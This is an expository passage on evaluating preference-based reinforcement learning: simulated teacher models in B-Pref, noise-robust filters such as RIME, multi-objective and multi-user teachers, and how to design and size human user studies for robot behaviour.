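The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of what the current agent earns in an average clip. For example, if an agent averages 800 points in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step clip earns 40 on average and the threshold is 4. The Equal teacher calls two clips a tie if they differ by less than 4 points. If the same agent averaged 50 points per episode when it was worse, its threshold was 0.25 then.

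### The same setting can mean different faults

The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. If a benchmark's designers multiply every reward by 10, a gap of 0.5 between two clips becomes 5, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 62% to 99%, even though the robot and the clips are the same. Clip length has a similar effect. If one clip is better by 0.05 points per step, the Stoc teacher prefers it 78% of the time when the clips last 25 steps and 92% of the time when they last 50.

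Clip length also affects how much the Myopic teacher discounts early steps. In a 50-step clip, the first step has about 0.6% of the last step's weight, and the final ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. In a 25-step clip, the first step has about 8% of the last step's weight.

Suppose the delivery robot earns one point per step for driving well. In one 50-step clip, it drives well for only the first 40 steps, and in another, for only the last 20. The Oracle prefers the first clip, 40 points to 20, but the Myopic teacher prefers the second because the discounted totals are 3.4 for the first clip and 8.8 for the second.

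An evaluator who wants comparable teachers on different tasks should therefore report how often each teacher disagrees with the Oracle, along with β and γ.

### Tasks, budgets and scores

B-Pref has four tasks. Two are walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies, one with a two-legged walker and the other with a four-legged robot (Quadruped). The other two, Button Press and Sweep Into, are robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Clips last 50 steps in the walking tasks and 25 in the arm tasks. The budgets are 500 to 2,000 questions for the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm tasks.

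For the walking tasks, the score is

normalised return = average return after learning from feedback / average return after learning from the ground-truth reward.

A score of 1 means learning from answers worked as well as learning from the reward itself. For the arm tasks, Lee and colleagues use the share of successful attempts.

Like percentage gains in expected utility, this ratio depends on where zero is on the reward scale. An agent that earns −10 when the comparison agent earns −5 scores 2, although it did worse. Moving zero by adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the Oracle's answers, because both clips in a pair have the same length and the constant cancels out.

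### What the first experiments found

Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods, running each ten times. PrefPPO, their version of a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains the agent only on recent experience. PEBBLE stores all past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. In both methods, the agent first explored without feedback, and the questions selected were ones on which several copies of the reward model gave different predictions.

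PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with especially large gains on the robot arm. Both methods used the same exploration and chose questions in the same way, so PEBBLE's advantage probably comes from reusing experience and from the underlying learning algorithm.

Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which can give wrong answers. Softening the reward model's training labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05 barely helped.

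On Quadruped, Skip and Equal produced better agents than the Oracle. Lee and colleagues show this only in plots, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later published figures for PEBBLE with the same kinds of teacher. These are average returns over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 ± 44 | 620 ± 194 |
| Equal | 931 ± 18 | 743 ± 107 |
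| Skip | 904 ± 27 | 776 ± 66 |
| Myopic | 763 ± 166 | 623 ± 200 |

On Quadruped, Skip leads the Oracle by about 1.7 standard errors. That is weak evidence on its own, but Lee and colleagues found the same order. The benefit doesn't extend to every method. MRN, another method Cheng and colleagues tested, did slightly better on Quadruped with the Oracle than with Skip or Equal.

Ties may help the reward model learn more accurate gaps between similar clips. If the true totals of two clips differ by 0.1, the Oracle still picks a winner, and training pushes the model towards predicting that clip with certainty, which requires a large gap in reward. A tie instead pushes the predicted gap towards zero, which is much closer to the true difference.

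The choice of questions also mattered on Quadruped. PEBBLE did best when it asked about pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. The agent earned more reward with these pairs even though the Equal teacher called more of them ties, which gave the reward model fewer clear answers. Choosing varied pairs worked no better than choosing at random. Asking half or twice as many questions in the first session made little difference on most tasks.

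### A filter for random errors

Wrong answers about obvious pairs are particularly harmful. The reward model's training penalty for an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer. If the model gives each of two clips a 50% chance of being preferred, the penalty is 0.69 whichever one the teacher picks. If it gives one clip a 99% chance and the teacher picks the other, the penalty is 4.6, and training changes the model much more to fit the mistake.

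Cheng and colleagues used this to detect mistakes with RIME, which adds a filter to PEBBLE. The filter keeps answers with a penalty below a threshold that it recalculates during training. It reverses answers with a penalty above 6.9, which means the reward model gave them less than one chance in a thousand, and ignores the rest. The filter works only if the reward model is already roughly right, so RIME also trains the model during the exploration period, before any answers arrive.

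They tested RIME with the Mistake teacher at several error rates. These are averages over five runs:

| Task | Wrong answers | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 10% | 749 | 909 |
| Walker, return | 30% | 431 | 741 |
| Button Press, success rate | 10% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Button Press, success rate | 30% | 22% | 80% |

The teacher answered twice as many questions in the 30% tests, so the table understates the damage from the extra errors.

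### Errors that depend on the clips

The Mistake teacher errs equally often on every pair, but people are more likely to err when two clips look alike or an important detail is hard to see. A wrong answer about a close pair has about the same penalty as a right one, so RIME's filter has little basis for telling them apart.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested errors of this kind in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers wrong and varied which pairs of clips the errors fell on. Some errors fell on clips with similar movements, some on clips with very different joint forces, and some on pairs for which the reward model predicted nearly equal rewards. Other tests combined these criteria. They trained each method five times per setting, with 1,000 answers for Walker and HalfCheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped.

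The most dramatic results came from HalfCheetah with 40% wrong answers:

| Where the errors fell | RIME's return | PEBBLE's return |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 309 | 234 |
| On similar clips | 270 | 231 |
| On pairs with close predicted rewards | 2 | 188 |
| On similar clips with close predicted rewards | 0.04 | 280 |

RIME failed completely in the last two rows, while PEBBLE, which has no filter, still learned something. Errors confined to similar clips did much less harm. Li and colleagues suggest this is because similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so the teacher's choice between them matters less.

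The two worst kinds of error are also the least realistic, because the program places them where the current reward model is least certain, and a person doesn't know where that is. A person's mistakes may well overlap with the model's uncertainty, since people and the model both have trouble with close pairs, but the mistakes wouldn't follow that uncertainty exactly as it changes during training.

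Across the three walking and running tasks, RIME's average return was lower with these targeted errors than with random ones in 83% of comparisons at the 10% error rate. At the three higher rates, the share was 46%, 75% and 67%. These counts include a type of error designed to get past RIME's filter. They also include any lower average, however small the gap. On Quadruped at 10%, errors based on joint forces count as harder than random ones because RIME averaged 568 instead of 575, although the standard deviations were 168 and 270. All eight types of targeted error on a task are also compared with the same random-error baseline, so if that baseline is high by chance, all eight can look harmful.

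Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Its rivals were PEBBLE and two other methods without a filter, RUNE and SURF. The final averages in their tables support a weaker conclusion. These counts cover the seven types of targeted error on which they tested all four methods, at four error rates:

| Task | At least one unfiltered method beat RIME | PEBBLE beat RIME |
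|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 24 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| Walker | 13 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
| Quadruped | 8 of 28 | 4 of 28 |

In the middle column, the unfiltered methods have three chances to win. In direct comparisons, PEBBLE usually won on HalfCheetah and usually lost on the other two tasks. The filter is therefore unreliable, but it often helps.

RIME also did worse in this study with the random errors it was built to handle. On Walker with 30% random errors and 1,000 answers, Cheng and colleagues reported returns of 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE, while Li and colleagues reported 363 and 535. The reason is unclear, but some of RIME's weakness in the newer study evidently does not depend on where the errors fall.

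### The error rate alone is a poor guide

Li and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that interprets images, as the teacher. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the smallest version of the model gave wrong answers about 46% of the time. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes were on images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so its answers still showed clearly that a fallen pole was bad.

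The medium-sized version erred only 7% of the time, but its agent scored −158, worse than the −22 of an agent trained with 7% random errors. Li and colleagues ran the larger versions only once each, so that difference may be due to chance. In a harder task, none of the versions produced an agent that could use a robot arm to move a football into a goal.

An evaluator can show more by reporting the teacher's errors separately for close and obvious pairs, and this information may also help with training. On Walker, Li and colleagues knew how many errors there were and that they fell on similar clips, so they could leave out the most suspect answers. Doing so consistently gave better results than RIME. In practice, researchers would first have to find out what kinds of mistakes their teachers make.

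### Simulated users with different wishes

All of B-Pref's teachers base their answers on one reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined B-Pref's errors with 30 simulated users with different preferences. Each user weights three features of a robot's movement. For a simulated ant, these are stability, keeping direction and matching a target speed. The user calls a single clip good if its weighted score, from 0 to 1, is above 0.5.

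For each label, the program picks one of the five B-Pref faults at random and applies an adapted version of it. The adapted Skip fault, for example, removes labels at random because there is no second clip to compare. A milder set of faults alters 16% of the labels, and a more severe set alters 28%.

The adapted Stoc fault shows how much the scale matters. In the milder set β is 1, as in B-Pref, but the program now applies it to the distance between a score and 0.5, which is at most 0.5. Even a perfect clip gets a "good" label only 62% of the time, whereas the same β in B-Pref can give nearly perfect answers.

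Kim and colleagues' method, PREC, sorts the users into two, three or five groups and trains one policy for each group. With 50 labels from each of 30 users, a reward model for each user would have 50 labels to learn from, while a model for each of three equal groups would have 500. A single model for everyone would have 1,500, but those labels would contradict one another.

They scored each user's policy using that user's own weights, without the labelling errors. They reported the average score, the average among the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean, which penalises unequal results. With three or five groups, PREC ranked at or near the top on most robots and measures, and this largely held at both error levels.

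The overall average does not show how low the scores are for the worst-off users. Across the three settings for the number of groups, the average score was 0.47 for all users of the ant robot but only 0.17 for the worst-off 30%. For HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.80 and 0.57.

### Teachers for several objectives

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) use a simulated teacher to train a preference-conditioned agent. Each question includes two clips and a set of weights. The teacher, which never makes mistakes, calculates the weighted sum of each clip's discounted return vector. It picks the clip with the higher sum, or calls a tie if the sums are equal.

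The same pair of clips can therefore get opposite answers under different weights. The reward model learns a separate reward for each objective from many such answers, and the agent then trains on these rewards with random weights.

Mu and colleagues compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but received the true rewards. They measured hypervolume and realised expected utility, with five runs per task:

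| Task | Realised expected utility | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | about the same | not described in the text |
| Fruit Tree, six nutrients | about the same | higher with feedback |
| Resource Gathering | close to the best | lower with feedback |
| Energy storage | higher with feedback | about the same |
| Highway driving | higher with feedback | higher with feedback |

The true rewards contain everything the teacher knows, so better information can't explain why the agent trained on feedback did better. Its learned rewards may have been easier to train on. On the highway task, the agent with the true rewards improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly. Mu and colleagues suggest that it had learned to drive aggressively before it learned the penalty for collisions. A result "better than the true reward" can therefore mean that the comparison agent trained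 badly.

The questions would be hard for people to answer. In each feedback session, a person would have to judge 300 pairs of clips under each of 10 sets of weights. At ten seconds per answer, those 3,000 answers would take more than eight hours. The person would also have to judge the same pair as someone who cares mostly about speed, then as someone who cares mostly about safety.

LEMUR, which learns from several teachers with conflicting wishes, needs similar role-play. If a teacher weights speed and care equally, clips that earn (10, 1) and (1, 10) are both worth 5.5, so it's impossible to tell from the teacher's answers which clip was the fast one. Adikari and colleagues therefore ask each simulated teacher to judge under weights that vary slightly around its own. This helps the reward model separate the objectives, but a real teacher would have to answer as somebody with slightly different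 priorities.

### What these teachers can't test

B-Pref's six teachers can choose the wrong clip, give less weight to the start of a clip or skip a query, but they all judge by the same fixed reward. Suppose the delivery robot's ground-truth reward covers only speed and undamaged parcels, and the robot learns to take a shortcut through flower beds. The Oracle teacher prefers the clip with the shortcut because it earns more reward, and the other five will usually agree. The robot's normalised return goes up, although its owner would never choose that policy.

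Simulating users with different weights reduces this problem only a little. Their feedback varies in how much weight it gives to stability or speed, but it can't reflect anything that the benchmark's designers left out.

Two additional tests would make the results more informative. The first uses a teacher that answers at random. B-Pref's program allows this with β = 0, though none of the six teachers uses that setting. If an agent still scores well with this teacher, the feedback contributes little to its score. This test is especially relevant to Kim and colleagues' experiments, where the agents learn from stored data and two fifths of that data comes from expert policies. The second test gives the teacher an unusual reward, such as one for walking backwards, and scores the agent on that reward. It checks whether the agent follows its teacher when the reward is one the benchmark's designers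 didn't plan for.

Neither test can show whether the simulated errors resemble human ones, and Cheng and colleagues also leave this question open. When five students without robotics training judged a simulated robot's backflips, their answers differed from the scripted teacher's nearly 40% of the time. B-Pref's framework would treat all those differences as errors, even if some students preferred a different backflip.

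## Asking people to judge

What a study with people can establish depends on the job those people do.

In some studies, people act as **teachers** by comparing clips during training. These studies test whether an algorithm can learn from real people's answers. Researchers usually still score the finished agent with the benchmark's reward, so the studies don't test whether anyone likes the result.

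**Judges** watch finished behaviour and say which agent they prefer. They can also assess behaviour that no benchmark rewards. For example, *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used 300 human answers to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips, and somebody has to watch the robot to know whether it succeeded.

**Users** choose one policy from a solution set. Their choices reveal which policies somebody wants and which ones only raise the set's score.

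### How often people and scripts agree

The five students who judged backflips for Cheng and colleagues agreed with the scripted teacher a little over 60% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two teachers who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both teachers pick the first clip half the time, 60% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

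Kim and colleagues compared human and scripted answers on maze, walking and robot-arm tasks, and described the disagreement as quite high on all of them. In one pair of clips, the script chose the one in which a four-legged robot had flipped over but was closer to its goal, while the human teacher chose the other.

The human teachers were the researchers, who followed written rules. For a two-legged walker, they were supposed to mark a clip down if the robot was about to fall or walked on one leg, even if it travelled farther. The benchmark's reward combines forward speed, low effort and a bonus for staying up, but doesn't reward a normal gait. Some of the disagreement between people and scripts therefore comes from the instructions rather than from differences in how they judge.

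Kim and colleagues say that most datasets, including some with 500 questions, took at most ten minutes to label. For 500 questions, that is at most 1.2 seconds per question, but each clip lasts three seconds. Either the reported time is wrong or the teachers didn't watch every clip to the end.

An evaluator can make agreement rates easier to interpret by having two people answer the same questions. If they agree 75% of the time, a script that agrees with each of them 70% of the time is nearly as good a substitute as another person.

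### What human answers do to the trained agent

Kim and colleagues trained agents on both kinds of answers, using three reward models. The simplest scores each moment separately. The history model also considers what happened earlier in the clip. Their own model, Preference Transformer, considers the history and gives some moments more weight than others. These are the average scores, with higher being better:

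| Reward model | Maze, scripted | Maze, human | Walking and hopping, scripted | Walking and hopping, human | Robot arm, scripted | Robot arm, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 26.3 | 20.2 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| History | 39.0 | 24.3 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.0 | 49.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

On walking and hopping, the history model did best with scripted answers and Preference Transformer did best with human ones. The history model's lead with scripted answers is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the two models may be equally good there. Even so, a researcher who tested only with scripted answers would not have known that the history model would be 13 points behind with human answers.

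Agents sometimes learn better from human answers than from scripted ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) paired Preference Transformer with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. With CQL, agents did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones, while with the other algorithm, results were similar for both kinds of answers. An and colleagues conclude that the two kinds "should not be treated interchangeably".

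In a more recent comparison, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from only ten answers and extends them to thousands of other pairs of clips that look similar on video. Over seven datasets, the agents averaged 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the gap comes from one walking dataset, where the scores were 108.1 and 90.8. Without it, the averages are 73.7 and 72.9.

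That comparison leaves out a hopping dataset on which the methods they tried failed even with many scripted answers. They used only human answers for that dataset, so the seven-dataset average probably understates how much the choice of teacher matters.

Luu and colleagues also trained agents on the same data with every reward set to zero, which shows how much an agent can learn without a teacher. These agents averaged 54.2 on the seven datasets, so scripted answers added about 24 points and human answers about 21. On the walking dataset, however, the agents without a teacher scored 100.7, about ten points more than those with human teachers.

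That doesn't prove the human answers were bad. They came from Kim and colleagues, whose rules penalised an abnormal gait, while the score rewards speed. The agents may have learned to walk more normally and scored lower as a result. Somebody would have to watch them walk to find out.

### Why a person may prefer the clip with less reward

B-Pref's scripted teachers add up the reward earned in each clip. Kim and colleagues note that W. Bradley Knox and colleagues had found people disagreeing with scripts even in simple grid worlds, and in 2022 proposed a different model of how people judge. In that model, people consider a clip's regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible:

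regret = V(start) − (reward earned in the clip + V(end)).

Here V is the most reward the agent could still earn from a given situation.

Suppose the delivery robot loses a point per step and earns 50 for delivering its parcel. In two clips, it starts 20 steps from the customer's door and drives ten steps, straight towards the door in one and directly away from it in the other. Both clips earn −10, so a script that adds up rewards scores them equally. At the start, the robot could still earn 30. Driving towards the door leaves it ten steps away, where it can still earn 40, so the regret is 30 − (−10 + 40) = 0. Driving away leaves it 30 steps from the door, where it can still earn 20, so the regret is 20. Most people would surely prefer the first clip. Kim and colleagues found a similar case in a maze, where the human teacher noticed which way the robot was heading but the script didn't account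 for it.

The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Suppose one robot starts two steps from the door, wanders and delivers the parcel on its tenth step, while another starts 30 steps away and drives ten steps straight towards the door. The first earns 40 with a regret of 8, and the second earns −10 with a regret of 0. If a person picks the second robot, the answer will push a reward model that assumes summed reward towards undervaluing deliveries.

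Regret is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People can judge regret only if they know roughly what the best behaviour would be, which is easy for a robot driving to a door but hard for a walking robot with six joints. Kim and colleagues emphasise that striking moments, such as a fall, influence people more than the rest of a clip. Both explanations fit the example of the flipped robot in the maze.

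### When judges compare customised agents

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge a preference-conditioned agent. Their simulated robot searches a house for an object and has five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. They wrote five scenarios, including one where the user is late for a meeting and another where a child is asleep. They inferred weights for each scenario in several ways, then ran the robot with them.

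Participants read a scenario and saw two runs, one made for that scenario and one made for another. They chose the run they preferred in that situation. The win rate is how often they chose the run made for the scenario, so random choices would give 50%. Hwang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights chosen by experts.

| How the weights were inferred | Cosine with experts' weights | Win rate |
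|---|---|---|
| One demonstration by a person | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two runs | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five runs | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| One written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.61 | 60.0% |

Ranking the methods by cosine and by the judges' answers gives the same best and worst methods but a different order for the others. ChatGPT's weights ranked fourth by cosine and second by the judges' answers. Comparing groups also saved less work than the number of answers suggests, because people had to watch 100 runs in each of the three versions.

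The main paper doesn't state how many people took part, so it's unclear how precise these win rates are. Distinguishing a 65.0% win rate from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 40 independent choices, and a 55.2% win rate would take about 350.

Some of the scenarios call for similar behaviour, which limits how high the win rate can go. A user who is late and a user whose robot is low on battery both want a quick search. Five scenarios give 20 ordered pairs, and if people choose more or less at random in four of them, even a perfect robot would average 90%. People may also have preferred a run simply because the robot found the object. In simulation, it succeeded 68% of the time when exploring the house had priority and 50% of the time when safety did.

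The study also didn't compare the customised robots with a single robot designed for everyone. A customer with utility min(speed, care) who sees only the delivery robot's fast and careful policies will pick one of them, but would have preferred a robot that always follows the compromise policy. Hwang and colleagues' results are evidence that the weights change the robot's behaviour in a direction people recognise, but they can't show that customisation is better than a good compromise.

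Kim and colleagues had judges, again the researchers themselves, compare agents trained with their three reward models by watching anonymised runs in mazes. The judges preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer. Hiding the names removes only part of the bias, since researchers may recognise their own agent by how it moves. The judges also skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally, so the results don't measure how often the preferred agent performed well.

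Watching an agent may not reveal a fault in the test. An and colleagues later reported that this maze benchmark always tests agents with the same goal, although its training data is based on random goals. When they made the test goals random too, one algorithm's score on a medium-sized maze fell from 62 to 1.5.

### Letting people choose from the solution set

*Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) describes a training method in which the user repeatedly picks a favourite from the current undominated policies, and the program then searches for policies better than that favourite. Zeng tested the method with an artificial utility function instead of a real user. The method tended to find a preferred policy faster when that function strongly favoured one objective. Unlike the function, people can get confused by a long list or change their minds after seeing what is available,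 so tests with people could turn out differently.

Testing a finished solution set with people requires no further training. Suppose an evaluator shows 30 owners the three policies in set A and no owner picks the compromise. The compromise contributes 16 of A's 35 points of hypervolume, so almost half the score comes from a policy that none of these owners chose.

Thirty owners are still too few to dismiss the compromise. If a share p of all owners would choose it, the chance that none of n randomly chosen owners does is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 owners, this chance stays above 5% for any p up to about 9.5%. Set A overtakes set B on expected utility once about 8.6% of owners have utility min(speed, care), so 30 rejections don't settle which set ranks higher. If 34 owners had all rejected the compromise, the upper limit on p would be just below 8.6%.

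The evaluator can also ask each owner to choose a favourite policy from A, a favourite from B, and then the better of the two. The share of owners who choose the policy from B is a direct check on both hypervolume, which ranks A first when measured from (0, 0), and expected utility for uniform linear owners, which ranks B first. Owners don't have to state a utility function, but their choices show only which set they prefer, not by how much.

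### A procedure for a user study

A study of a customised delivery robot could go as follows.

1. **Recruit the people who will use the robot.** These should include depot managers, who care about monthly averages, as well as customers who send one parcel. The robot's designers shouldn't take part.
2. **Ask for preferences before showing any behaviour.** People who have already seen the robot may adjust their wishes to what it can do. If the evaluator learns the weights from comparisons, those clips shouldn't appear again in the test.
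3. **Prepare three robots for each person.** One receives the person's own weights, one receives another participant's weights, and one has fixed behaviour that suits the average participant. The designers should put as much effort into the fixed robot as into the customised one. If people prefer their own weights to somebody else's, the preference input works. If they also prefer the customised robot to the fixed one, customisation is worth having.
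4. **Show unlabelled pairs of full episodes.** A three-second clip can't show whether the parcel arrived. Both robots should start in the same conditions, and the evaluator should pick episodes at random and not choose the best ones. The order of the pairs and the side on which each robot appears should be random too.
5. **Allow "no preference" and "neither".** The first means that two robots are equally good, and the second means that the person wouldn't accept either.
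6. **Repeat some pairs later with the sides swapped.** This measures how consistent each person is.
7. **Report the results for each person as well as the average.**

Letting people answer "neither" can change the conclusion. Suppose people reject both robots in 60 of 100 pairs and prefer the customised robot in 30 of the other 40. The customised robot wins 75% of the pairs where people chose a robot, but it was both preferred and acceptable in only 30% of all pairs.

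An average can also hide opposite opinions. If the customised robot wins 60% of all choices, everyone may prefer it slightly, or 60% of people may always choose it while the other 40% always choose the fixed robot. In the second case, the owner of the robot fleet should offer both. With 20 pairs per person, the customised robot has to win at least 15 for that person's result to differ clearly from chance. Even if nobody had a preference, about one person in 50 would still choose it 15 or more times by luck.

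### How many people to ask

Suppose the customised robot truly wins 60% of choices. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need 194 choices, each from a different person. The evaluator would need only 85 if the true win rate were 65%, but 783 if it were 55%.

Choices by the same person aren't independent, because someone who prefers the customised robot once is likely to prefer it again. If the correlation between two choices by the same person is ρ and each person makes m choices, the number of people needed is about

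194 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

With a correlation of 0.2, this gives:

| Pairs per person | People | Total choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 70 | 350 |
| 20 | 47 | 940 |
| 100 | 41 | 4,100 |

Going from 20 to 100 pairs per person reduces the number of people needed by only six and makes each session five times as long. The study needs at least 39 people, however many pairs each person judges. About 20 pairs each is a reasonable compromise, since it also gives a rough result for each person. The evaluator should estimate the correlation in a small pilot study and recruit extra people to allow for answers of "neither".

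Detecting a small difference between two methods requires a larger sample. An and colleagues fine-tuned a language model in two ways and compared each version with the original on 300 prompts, taking the majority choice of three paid workers. Their method beat the original 69.7% of the time, and the standard method beat it 66.7% of the time. The standard error of that three-point difference is about 3.8 points if the two tests were independent, so the study is good evidence that both methods helped but not that one was better than the other.

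### Mistakes people make as judges

Repeated pairs let the evaluator estimate how often people pick the robot they don't really prefer. If a person does this with probability e each time, independently, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

(1 − e)² + e².

A judge who repeats 82% of their answers when shown the same pairs again has an error rate of about 10%. Errors pull win rates towards one half, so a study with careless judges makes customisation look less useful than it is. If the customised robot is truly better for a group in 70% of pairs, judges with a 10% error rate will choose it 66% of the time, and those with a 20% error rate will choose it 62% of the time.

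People can also change their standards during a session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed ratings from 50 people who each watched agents learn three video games for five or ten minutes per game. People often gave very different ratings to moments that looked alike. Ji and Chen suspect that viewers reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to pursue the goal. The evidence comes from plots of image similarity and was weaker for bowling, the simplest game. A study can easily reduce the risk by mixing the agents throughout the session, so that none of them appears only when people are fresh or only when they are tired.

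Ji and Chen learn from these ratings by comparing only moments within the same five seconds, when a person's standards have had little time to change, and by counting small differences as ties. They combine the 50 people's reward models by voting. In their more complex games, agents trained on the combined answers did better than agents trained on an expert-designed reward.

Voting works there because all the viewers want the agent to win the same game. With a customized agent, people may disagree because they want different things. If 30 owners want speed and 20 want care, a majority vote treats the 20 owners' answers as errors and selects the fast policy for everyone. The evaluator should combine answers only from people who stated similar preferences, and check whether each person answers repeated pairs consistently to distinguish carelessness from a real difference in taste.

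Other mistakes are consistent, so repetition won't reveal them. Kim and colleagues told their teachers that a hopping robot should use little energy, but a video doesn't show energy use. A judge who relies on the video may choose a smooth-looking robot that drains its battery, and do so every time. The evaluator should show such quantities beside the video, in units the user understands, like deliveries per charge.
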